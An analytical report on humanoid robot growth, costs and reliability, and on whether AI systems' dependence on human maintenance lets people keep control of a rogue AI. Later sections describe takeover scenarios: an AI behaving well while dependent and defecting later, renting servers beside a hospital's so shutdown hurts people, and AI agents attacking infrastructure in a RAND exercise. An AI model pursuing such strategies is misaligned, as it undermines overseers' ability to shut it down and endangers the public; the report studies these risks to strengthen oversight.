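The number of humanoid robots is growing quickly. Manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). The year's total had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to the same firm's data, reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). The figure for all of 2025 was 16,000, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*.

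Other firms get different totals. *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026) reports one count of about 13,000 humanoids for 2025, and CGTN (2026) reports another of about 18,000. The industry doesn't agree on what counts as a humanoid. According to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), the Chinese company Unitree objects to counting robots on wheels, which its rival AgiBot sells.

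Most of these robots don't do physical work that a person would otherwise be paid for. In Counterpoint's figures for the first half of 2026, 33.6% went into entertainment, 27% into research and producing training data, and 19% into guiding visitors. Another 12.8% went into manufacturing and 4.9% into logistics, which together amount to about 3,900 robots.

Another count, in WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), puts "industrial and commercial applications" at more than 70%. The two counts roughly agree if entertainers and guides are treated as commercial, since Counterpoint's shares then also add up to about 70%.

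Prices range from about as much as a good laptop to more than many luxury cars. The figures below are from *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Daily Maverick, Binder, and Crowe, 2026).

| Robot | Price | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Noetix Bumi | Under $1,600 | For interacting with people, not for work |
| Unitree G1 | About $13,500 | The size of a child |
| Tesla Optimus | $20,000 | A reported target |
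| Agility Digit | About $200,000 | Carries crates and parts in warehouses and factories |

Customers who buy a Digit also pay about $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Over the five years that Agility expects the robot to last, that comes to $180,000, nearly as much as its purchase price.

Brooks doubts that robots will get cheaper the way computers did. Engineers made chips cheaper by making them smaller, but a robot has to stay big enough to lift things. In an interview quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), he says prices might "perhaps" fall to a quarter of their current level, which would bring Digit down to $50,000. Binder expects a humanoid to cost tens of thousands of dollars once factories make as many of them as cars, so Brooks and Binder disagree less about price than their conclusions suggest.

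Some robots already do routine jobs. According to The Robot Report, Digit moved more than 100,000 crates for the logistics company GXO in 2025, or about 270 a day. In Nanchang, AgiBot's G2 places new tablet computers in a testing machine and separates the good ones from the faulty ones. AgiBot needed four months to get the first workstation running but one or two weeks for each later one, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). These are real jobs, unlike dancing or running a half marathon, but each robot handles the same few objects in the same place all day, while a repair robot would meet a different fault each time.

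The most helpful figure would be the average number of hours a robot works between failures, but none of the large manufacturers seems to publish it. Agility says its Digit robots have worked 65,000 hours across nine sites. That total is only about what one person works in 32 years, and it doesn't show how often the robots broke down.

IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* reports that the G2 ran for 140 hours without a break and succeeded 99.9% of the time. At the line's reported rate of 310 tablets an hour, that would mean about one failed attempt every three hours. The run also lasted less than six days, so a robot that has to go back to the factory every week, like the one with weak elbows that Lee imagined, could have passed the same test.

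Operating hours also seldom show how much human help the robots had. Brooks points out that people watch "self-driving" taxis remotely and occasionally send them instructions, and a humanoid could work thousands of hours with similar help.

Factories need unusually reliable robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* notes that a plant with 99% reliability still loses about five hours a month, and that stopping a production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. Even if an AI could maintain itself with less reliable robots, companies would have to buy those robots first, and they will judge them by this stricter standard.

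### From a working robot to 100 million a year

Lee thinks that if engineers built a prototype tomorrow that could do everything a person can, it would take another 10 to 20 years to deploy 100 million or a billion robots that were cheap and easy to repair.

He bases this partly on a mistake of his own. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where a company called Starship was running delivery robots, boxes on wheels that brought people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked so well that he wrote they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He doesn't know exactly why, but he suspects that the company had to make the robots more reliable and easier to repair, that people still had to maintain them, and that the profits were small.

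Lee's other example is the self-driving taxi company Waymo. Ten years ago its software handled 99% of situations correctly, but nobody could predict how long it would take to cut mistakes a hundredfold and reach 99.99%. The cars now work, but Waymo still needs years to build enough of them and get permission to run them in more cities.

Cotra expects robots to spread faster in the industries that AI depends on, because companies there don't deal much with the public, face less regulation than taxi companies do, and like new technology. She doubts that rules, habits or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption there by more than a couple of years once the robots were capable enough. If a supplier was slow to automate, an AI company could take over the work. This seems more plausible for a chip factory than for the thousands of mines and repair firms further down the supply chain.

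In the debate, Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed the robots were good enough and output was doubling every year. Lee accepted that costs and production follow a fairly predictable curve once they get going, but said repairs were a separate problem. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), AgiBot similarly says that setting up mass production and long-term maintenance is an "entirely separate" challenge from making a prototype.

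The extrapolation itself is simple. If output doubles every D years, the time it takes to grow from A robots a year to B robots a year is

D × log₂(B / A)

The world made 38,000 robots in nine months, a rate of about 50,000 a year. Reaching 100 million a year, roughly the number of cars and lorries the world makes, means multiplying output by 2,000, or doubling it 11 times.

| Time for output to double | Time to reach 100 million a year | Date |
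|---|---|---|
| 7 months, as between 2025 and 2026 | 7 years | 2033 |
| 1 year | 11 years | 2037 |
| 14 months | 13 years | 2039 |
| 2 years | 22 years | 2048 |

The third row uses the growth rate forecast in IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), in which output rises from 50,000 robots in 2026 to 510,000 in 2030. The growth rate in the first row is probably too high to last. Output has tripled in a year, but from a very low base. Theme parks and laboratories can't buy 100 million robots, so factories and repair firms would have to buy them too.

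An AI might need fewer than 100 million robots a year. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. If robot output doubled every year from 2026, manufacturers would have built about 50 million in total by the end of 2035, just in time for her forecast. This assumes that none had broken down and that each could do one person's job.

Lee strongly emphasizes repairs because the number of working robots depends on how long each one lasts, as well as how many are made. If manufacturers made 100 million robots a year and each ran for five years, about 500 million would eventually be working at once. If each ran for only a week before being scrapped, fewer than two million would be working at once.

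### Robots that build robots

Output could double faster once robots did the work of making more robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, describes three stages in which this might happen. First, AI directs human workers, which the essay suggests could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and the robots and factories together could copy themselves about once a year using today's physical technology. Finally, extremely small machines do the building and copy themselves in days or weeks, though the essay calls this stage very speculative. The essay's main assumption is that AI can already do the mental work.

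Binder arrives at a similar figure for the second stage from American economic data:

1. Government tables record what each of 402 industries buys from all the others. Companion tables list the machines and buildings that each industry uses.
2. Binder assumes that robots and computer chips replace all the workers. The economy then has to make those as well.
3. A method devised by John von Neumann gives the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow if it put all its output into expanding.

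Output could double roughly every year. For example, if $10 million of factories and robots can make another $10 million worth in a year, after replacing whatever wears out, the total doubles annually. If people consumed half of the new output, the total would grow by 50% a year and double in about 20 months, which is also Binder's figure for an economy that reinvests half.

Today's economy can't grow like this because there would be no one to staff extra factories. Robots remove that limit, and Binder's estimate needs no new inventions beyond the AI itself. The doubling time is still well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Giving up fossil fuels would bring it closer to two years. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so more expensive ore wouldn't slow growth much.

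Growth would start more slowly, because the economy has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

Binder's calculation begins when AI can do, at a competitive price, any mental work that people do, and he says current systems aren't close to that. He mentions 2030 and 2050 as possible dates without choosing between them. If he is right about what happens next, Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years for scaling up is probably too long, but Lee could still be right that the first good robot is a long way off.

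The estimate also depends on how long robots last. Binder finds that making robots and chips ten times as expensive would hardly affect the growth rate. If the original estimate assumed robots that work for five years, this finding would also cover robots that work for six months, but not ones that wear out in a week.

### Would companies pay to automate the last few jobs?

Companies might keep people for the last few per cent of a job, as Lee expects, because a robot like Digit is expensive to leave idle. Agility rents Digit out for about $8,500 a month, and the venture capital firm Dynamo calculates that it costs the same as a warehouse worker if it runs for about 330 hours a month, or roughly two shifts a day. A busy warehouse could use it that much, but it would be a poor investment for a mine that needs somebody to free a jammed conveyor for an hour a week.

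Cheaper robots would change this. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. If the same robot did only one hour of useful work a week, it would take almost 20 years. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to move from one odd job to the next, which could shorten that time if the jobs weren't too far apart.

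Binder doesn't think a few leftover jobs would hold back growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers could move to it from the other 19, and production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. He expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then. This is a good answer to doubts about rapid growth, but such growth wouldn't make AI self-sufficient. An economy 20 times today's size that still needed people for one task in 20 would stop if everyone died, so an industrial explosion could happen well before AI could manage without human maintenance.

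### Machines that grow

Cotra also considers routes to self-maintenance besides robots. A superintelligent AI in a data centre might direct people and robots in laboratory research until they made something small, partly biological and able to copy itself. Eventually, she suggests, AI might run inside microscopic, bacteria-like machines that build themselves from common elements such as carbon and oxygen and copy themselves within hours.

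Living things can already do much of what robots can't, such as healing their own injuries and reproducing without chip-making machines. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* suggests breeding something like fruit flies, which can double their total weight every one to three days, and merging them into larger "biorobots" through a process like metamorphosis. The biorobots could build ordinary mines and factories without depending on a worldwide supply chain. Nobody knows how to do this, and the flies would need an enormous amount of food.

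The timing is harder to estimate than for robots because there is no production trend to extrapolate. If one gram of such machines doubled every day and never ran short of materials or energy, it would reach a million tonnes in 40 days. Almost all of the wait would therefore be spent inventing the first working machine. How long that takes depends on how quickly an AI far more intelligent than people could make scientific discoveries, which Cotra and Lee also disagree about.

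Lee compares the problem to flight. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but engineers are far from building a machine that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a bird. He accepts that enough clever AI would probably find a solution, though that solution might need a completely different kind of technology that took decades to develop. Cotra doesn't give this route a separate date, but says it is hard to be sure that its probability is very low. Her ten-year forecast includes it, so slow progress in robotics would count against the forecast without refuting it.

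### What would change their minds?

Both forecasters were asked what they would watch over the next two or three years, and they gave fairly specific answers.

| Observation | How it would change the forecast |
|---|---|
| Robot hands improve and humanoid production rises | Cotra would track both when judging the robot route |
| General-purpose robot software stops improving | Cotra would expect the robot route to take longer |
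| Machines take over few new tasks in chipmaking and power generation | Cotra would think progress was slower than she had expected |
| Humanoids become more numerous, capable, cheap and easy to repair faster than Lee expects | Lee would expect self-sufficiency sooner |
| Robotics advances quickly but companies make few humanoids | Lee would take it as a sign that people will keep an essential role |

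Cotra also wants to know whether robot hands are poor because nobody knows how to build better ones or because better ones cost too much. If a team could build an excellent hand for $100 million, the remaining task would be to make it cheaper. The problem would be much harder if nobody could build one at any price.

Cotra and Lee differ most over whether the robots have to be humanoid. Cotra would count any machine that took over a person's job in the supply chain. Lee regards humanoids as the early warning because he expects specialised machines to keep needing human helpers. He said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even if they weren't very good, would be a sign that he was wrong.

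By that test, 2026 offers some evidence against his view, since shipments have roughly tripled. But he had in mind cheap, reliable robots that could do most jobs despite having poor hands, and most of the new ones are entertaining visitors or producing training data. Repair records from the few thousand that work in factories and warehouses would be more useful than another shipment count. Agility and its competitors probably already have these records, because they have to set prices for maintenance.

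## Does human maintenance give people a way to keep control?

Until robots can do all the work that Cotra and Lee argue about, AI systems will need people to repair their machines. If an AI escaped control before then, those people could refuse to replace its broken parts and wait for it to fail. But this last resort would need a lot of cooperation, work slowly, and hurt many of the people who tried it.

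### What a refusal would require

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that switching off the computer would stop a dangerous AI in many settings. But it says people would have to identify the danger in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and stop those machines without creating a greater hazard. Withholding maintenance requires all of that, and it also requires people to act together, because an AI could keep buying repairs from anyone who hadn't joined in.

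Noticing the problem may be the hardest part. Nobody has a reason to stop servicing an AI that does its job and pays its bills. People may also see obvious harm without knowing its source. In the RAND exercise where the US president's advisers faced a cyberattack by AI agents, they needed to know who was responsible before they could shape an international response. A government that blamed a foreign army would probably leave the agents' servers running.

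People would then have to find the right machines, and copies of an AI might run at several sites, owned by different companies in different countries. Some of its work might also continue after its servers were switched off. For example, contractors it had already hired to build something might keep working.

A boycott of an AI needs more participants if the AI has alternatives. Suppose it can rent computers from 50 companies and needs only one of them. If each company has a 90% chance of refusing, and they decide independently, the chance that all 50 refuse is about 0.5%. Now suppose the AI also needs new chips, which depend on five companies that each make something nobody else can. If each independently has a 30% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one does is 83%. A boycott by a few specialised toolmakers could therefore succeed, while an attempt to get every cloud company to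 refuse would probably fail. But the toolmakers' boycott might not affect the AI for years.

### A data centre that also runs a hospital

The last condition is that people can tolerate the disruption from stopping maintenance. Suppose an AI that has escaped its developer's control is renting 200 of the 10,000 servers in a data centre. Another 300 hold a hospital's patient records, 500 process card payments, and the rest belong to other customers.

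If the technicians know which 200 servers the AI is using, they can switch them off within minutes. If they don't know, they could refuse to service the building, but the same pumps and generators support all 10,000 servers, so when the cooling failed, the hospital's records would go down along with the AI. Doctors couldn't look up a patient's allergies, shops couldn't take cards, and the driver who delivers diesel to the hospital's own generator might be unable to buy fuel.

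An AI depends on the technicians who maintain its data centre, but those technicians may depend on the same data centre. Their control over the AI then depends on which side can manage longer without it. An AI with copies in three other data centres could lose this one and keep running, while a hospital that stores its records there would be in trouble within hours. An AI that understood this might deliberately rent servers beside the hospital's.

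A second copy of the hospital's records, at a site with its own staff and power, would put the technicians in a much stronger position. But backups that look separate can fail together. If doctors had to log in to the second site through a server at the first, they would lose access to both if the first went down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also argues that finding out what emergency arrangements all rely on is more informative than counting them.

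### Slow pressure and fast harm

Stopping maintenance usually has no effect for a long time. The times below assume the illustrative failure rates from earlier in the report of 5% a year for chips alone and 20% a year for chips with the pumps and power supplies they need.

| What people withhold | When the AI would feel it | Who else would suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and diesel | When the batteries and fuel run out, within minutes or days | Everyone in the building, and possibly the whole area |
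| All repairs | About six months to lose 10% of its chips | Everyone in the building |
| Replacement chips only | About two years to lose 10% of its chips | Other customers who need those chips |
| Machines for making chips | Years | Most industries |

A cyberattack can do its damage in hours or days. In RAND's exercise, a week of game time passed before the advisers learnt what was attacking them. If people had refused all repairs during that week, the agents would have lost about 0.4% of their chips.

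Cutting the electricity is much faster than withholding maintenance, but the AI may control the switches. In the RAND exercise, the agents controlled robots, drones, and the control systems for water and power. Engineers would have had to disconnect equipment by hand while the agents tried to reconnect it remotely.

A fast attack could also make a coordinated refusal impossible. If telephones and the internet stopped working, repair firms couldn't agree on what to shut down. They also couldn't get engineers and spare parts to the faults that were keeping the telephones off, even if the country still had both.

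Vermeer, who proposed RAND's extinction study, has also explored three quicker ways to fight a rogue AI that has spread around the world. The United States could in theory carry them out alone and at short notice. The options are to detonate a nuclear weapon high above the ground so that its electromagnetic pulse damages electronics over a wide area, to shut down the global internet, or to deploy specialised AI tools against the rogue one. The first two would also harm people across whole countries by disabling systems they depend on.

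The need for human repair helps most after a shutdown of this kind. If engineers disconnect a data centre and remove a few metres of cable, an AI without robots or human helpers can't put the cable back. Withholding maintenance is a poor way to stop a running AI because it works slowly, but it could keep a switched-off one from recovering.

### Would an AI cooperate, or wait?

People might never need to refuse repairs if the AI's dependence on them gave it a reason to behave well. One hopeful view is that an AI that cared mainly about its own survival would find replacing its human workforce too expensive and risky. It could instead earn money online to pay for its servers and run quietly in the cloud, so it would want human society to continue.

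*The Silicon Leash*, a blog post by dnhkng, argues that a superintelligent AI and humanity would depend on each other. The AI would need chip factories that cost $20–40 billion each and the tacit knowledge of the people who run them. Humanity would need help with the economic crisis that AI had caused, so neither could safely turn on the other. But this balance looks fragile given the post's own forecast that AI will put so many office workers out of work that demand collapses, bringing down the chip industry. If so, an AI could lose its supply chain without anyone choosing to break it.

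Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, think people overestimate how much being useful to AI would protect them. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they argue that happy, healthy, free people are almost never the most efficient way to get anything done. Chess computers now play better alone than with a human partner, and doctors who use AI to make a diagnosis often do worse than the AI does by itself.

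Some people reply that human advice would still be valuable because people think differently from machines. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence could design a wide range of AI minds, which would be more varied than people and use less energy. They also object that people who tell hopeful stories start with an outcome they like, such as AI keeping humanity around, and then look for a reason an AI would want it. If they started with the AI's goals and looked for the most efficient way to achieve them, the answer would hardly ever be a flourishing human civilisation.

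Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is convincing about an AI that already has better tools than people, but it doesn't show when an AI will have them. The comparison with chess programs doesn't help answer that, because a chess program never has to replace its own power supply. If an AI needed people for another 20 years, it might treat them well during that time, and Yudkowsky and Soares could still be right about what it would do afterward.

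The hopeful view has a similar weakness, because the cost of replacing people won't stay the same. Companies are already paying to automate chip plants and build robots, and they could have covered most of that cost by the time the AI considered getting rid of people. If the AI was confident of succeeding, it could also run on salvaged hardware while it built a chip industry.

Waiting is risky for the AI, since its owner might replace it or discover what it wants. Suppose it expects to need people for ten more years. If the chance of being replaced or found out is 3% a year, it has about a 74% chance of lasting that long, but at 30% a year, it has less than a 3% chance. Careful monitoring and frequent new models would therefore make waiting less attractive. But, as in Heninger's dilemma, an AI that expected to be gone next year might take a bad gamble now.

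An AI that is waiting until it no longer needs people looks the same from the outside as one that is cooperating. Both keep customers happy, help the engineers and support improvements to the robots. Good behaviour while an AI depends on people is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave once it no longer does.

### Losing influence without a revolt

Automated maintenance could also weaken people's influence even if no AI ever turned against them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people partly because people direct them openly, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The second reason is that these systems can't function without human work, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. The paper suggests this second reason is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen a society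 that could run without human work.

In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want largely because people earn the money to pay for it. If machines did the work, that money would go elsewhere by default.

Governments rely on people for taxes, administration and defence. Police officers and soldiers can refuse an order, which limits even a dictator. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", one that lives on income such as oil revenue. Such a government needs little tax from its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them, and it can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

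Repair crews could also lose political leverage if robots replace them. If grid workers threaten to strike over a plan to cut pensions, the government negotiates because the power could go out within a day. Once robots maintain the grid, the workers can still march and vote, but a strike no longer threatens the power supply. This could happen without anyone planning it, even if the robots do exactly what their owners ask.

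If Lee is right about robots, electricians and mechanics could keep this kind of power longer than most office workers. But they might be few enough for a government to buy off with high pay, and their interests might differ from everyone else's.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that the state could replace lost wages by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money. But they warn that people would then depend on the government for their income, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes. They expect a similar problem if the state tried to protect culture from AI, because it would gain more control over what people read and believe.

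They describe a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. The industries that maintain human life might also lose out. A water company that earned most of its money from cooling data centres might stop repairing the pipes to a small town.

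A published reply, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, disputes the economic argument. It argues that people would lose their wages, but some would still own the companies, machines and land. If AI systems didn't earn wages, all income would go to those owners. If AI systems did earn wages, competition from new copies could push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left at more than 50%.

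The reply predicts that a small number of people will end up with power. It questions whether the American and Chinese leaders and the heads of the top AI companies would lose control if their AI systems told them the truth about what was happening, since they are few enough to make a deal and would have strong reasons to do so. As a guess, it puts the chance that AI is aligned (does what people intend) and everyone still loses power at a tenth of the chance of either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also argues that people would have time to respond to a gradual problem, and that handing decisions to a trustworthy AI could be an improvement.

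The two sides are closer than this suggests. The reply describes itself as very rough, and it agrees that most people could lose influence without anyone seizing power. It may make little difference to a grid worker whose strike no longer has any effect whether machines or a few dozen executives end up in control. Part of the remaining disagreement is about what "aligned" means. An AI that does what its developer wants could easily help that developer automate everyone else's job, while one that served the interests of humanity as a whole might refuse.

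Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios leave out conflict. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, each loss of influence makes the next more likely, and hardly anything counteracts the process. Jedlička points out that people act on what they expect as well as on what has happened. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation that AI will soon make people unnecessary could cause major upheaval before that happens.

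Repair workers are well placed to resist, because they could refuse to install or train the robots that would replace them. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect competition to weaken it. Jedlička's mechanisms don't show who would win, but they make a smooth decline less plausible. The conflict could also cause damage if it stopped people from maintaining water and power systems.

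### Counting people and watching for automated production

If AI systems' dependence on human maintenance gives people some protection, people need to know how much of that protection is left. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Cotra asks how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems. This is more precise than asking how many people work in the industry. A useful survey would list each mine, factory and power station that AI needs and record how long it could run with nobody there. The survey would also help anyone who wanted to threaten or bribe the workers at these sites, so governments might have to keep the details secret.

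Kulveit and colleagues propose broader measures, including how much of the economy's output comes from AI, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how much money they spend without supervision. These could miss a continued dependence on human maintenance, which a maintenance survey would show. For example, AI might make nearly all of a chip company's decisions while the company still couldn't run for a day without its technicians.

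Cotra has also suggested three thresholds for judging how far AI has taken over an industry. In Planned Obsolescence, she applies them to "AI production", meaning everything from power stations and chip plants to the machines that equip them.

| Threshold | What it means | Example for a plant that makes 1,000 chips a day |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Without people, output falls by less than 100% for the first time | The machines alone make 20 |
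| Parity | Removing the AI would hurt output more than removing the people | 400 without people, 300 without AI |
| Supremacy | Output rises when the people leave | 1,100 without people |

Adequacy matters most for control because it is the first point at which a strike by everyone in the industry wouldn't stop production. It is also the easiest point to miss, because no company would send its staff home to find out whether the machines could make 20 chips a day. A warning when the industry reached supremacy would come too late, because Cotra thinks that by then every country would depend on automated armed forces and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

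Regulators could look for adequacy by having engineers record every time a person steps in during normal work and investigate when the number falls close to zero. This is safer than asking plants to run without staff for a weekend, then a week. Those trials would be expensive, and a weekend wouldn't reveal faults that appear once a year. They would also give the AI the practice that Heninger hopes people would spot and prevent.

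Any warning that AI is becoming self-sufficient might come late. Cotra expects AI to take over AI research first, after which automating production would mostly require building enough robots and putting AI to work in enough places. In another post on Planned Obsolescence, she says developers shouldn't wait for self-sufficiency before putting safety measures in place. She also suggests watching individual models. A model that tried to take over soon would have to become less dependent on people, so it might start buying robots or spare parts that its task didn't require.

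### Keeping some steps in human hands

Governments could also reserve some of the maintenance work for people. The effect on reliability would depend heavily on which jobs they reserved. Suppose robots can replace a failed chip within a day, but a rule requires a person to do it, which takes two weeks. If 5% of chips fail each year, about 190 of every 100,000 would be out of action at any time, instead of 14. A data centre could easily tolerate losing that extra 0.2% of its capacity. But it would be unreasonable to require a two-week wait for a pump while a building overheated.

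The steps that are easiest to reserve for people also give them the least power. A repair can wait two weeks because the system runs well without it, so an AI could keep running for months if people refused to do it. The steps people could withhold to stop an AI quickly are the ones where a late or careless worker would do the most harm. People could instead reserve a step that is rare but essential, such as restoring power after a shutdown. If only a person with a physical key could do that, normal operation would be almost unaffected, and an AI that people had switched off would stay off. The rule would fail if the AI could persuade or pay someone with a key to restore the power.

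Reserving jobs for people could also put workers in danger. Climbing pylons and working underground kill people, and it would be hard to justify a miner's death to the family if a robot could have done the job but the government had reserved it to keep its leverage. People also make mistakes, which is a known problem in data centres. It would make more sense to reserve safe jobs, such as authorising restarts, and leave the dangerous ones to robots.

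The people in these roles would need to keep their skills. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in training once they think a job is about to disappear. This could happen long before robots can do the job, so a country could lose its expert technicians while it still needed them. They also suggest taxing AI revenue to subsidise human work in important sectors, which might pay for technicians to practise repairs that robots normally do.

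Competition is a bigger obstacle. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more money a restriction costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. If only some countries adopt it, the others may grow faster and become more powerful, so they expect limits on AI's influence to be mainly stopgaps. A restriction at a bottleneck would be harder to escape. If the one company that makes the most advanced lithography scanners required its own engineers to restart them, every plant that used the scanners would have to comply. But those plants would then have a strong reason to find another supplier or make do with older machines.

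Separating essential services from the machines that run AI would avoid most of these problems. The hospital in the earlier example could keep a copy of its records in another building and practise working on paper. The data centre could put AI servers on their own power and cooling circuits, so technicians could shut them down without affecting other customers. Its operator would need to decide in advance who can order a shutdown and what has to keep running. All of this costs money, and some hospitals would struggle to pay for a second site. But a second site would be of some use even if no AI ever misbehaved, because pumps and cables fail too.
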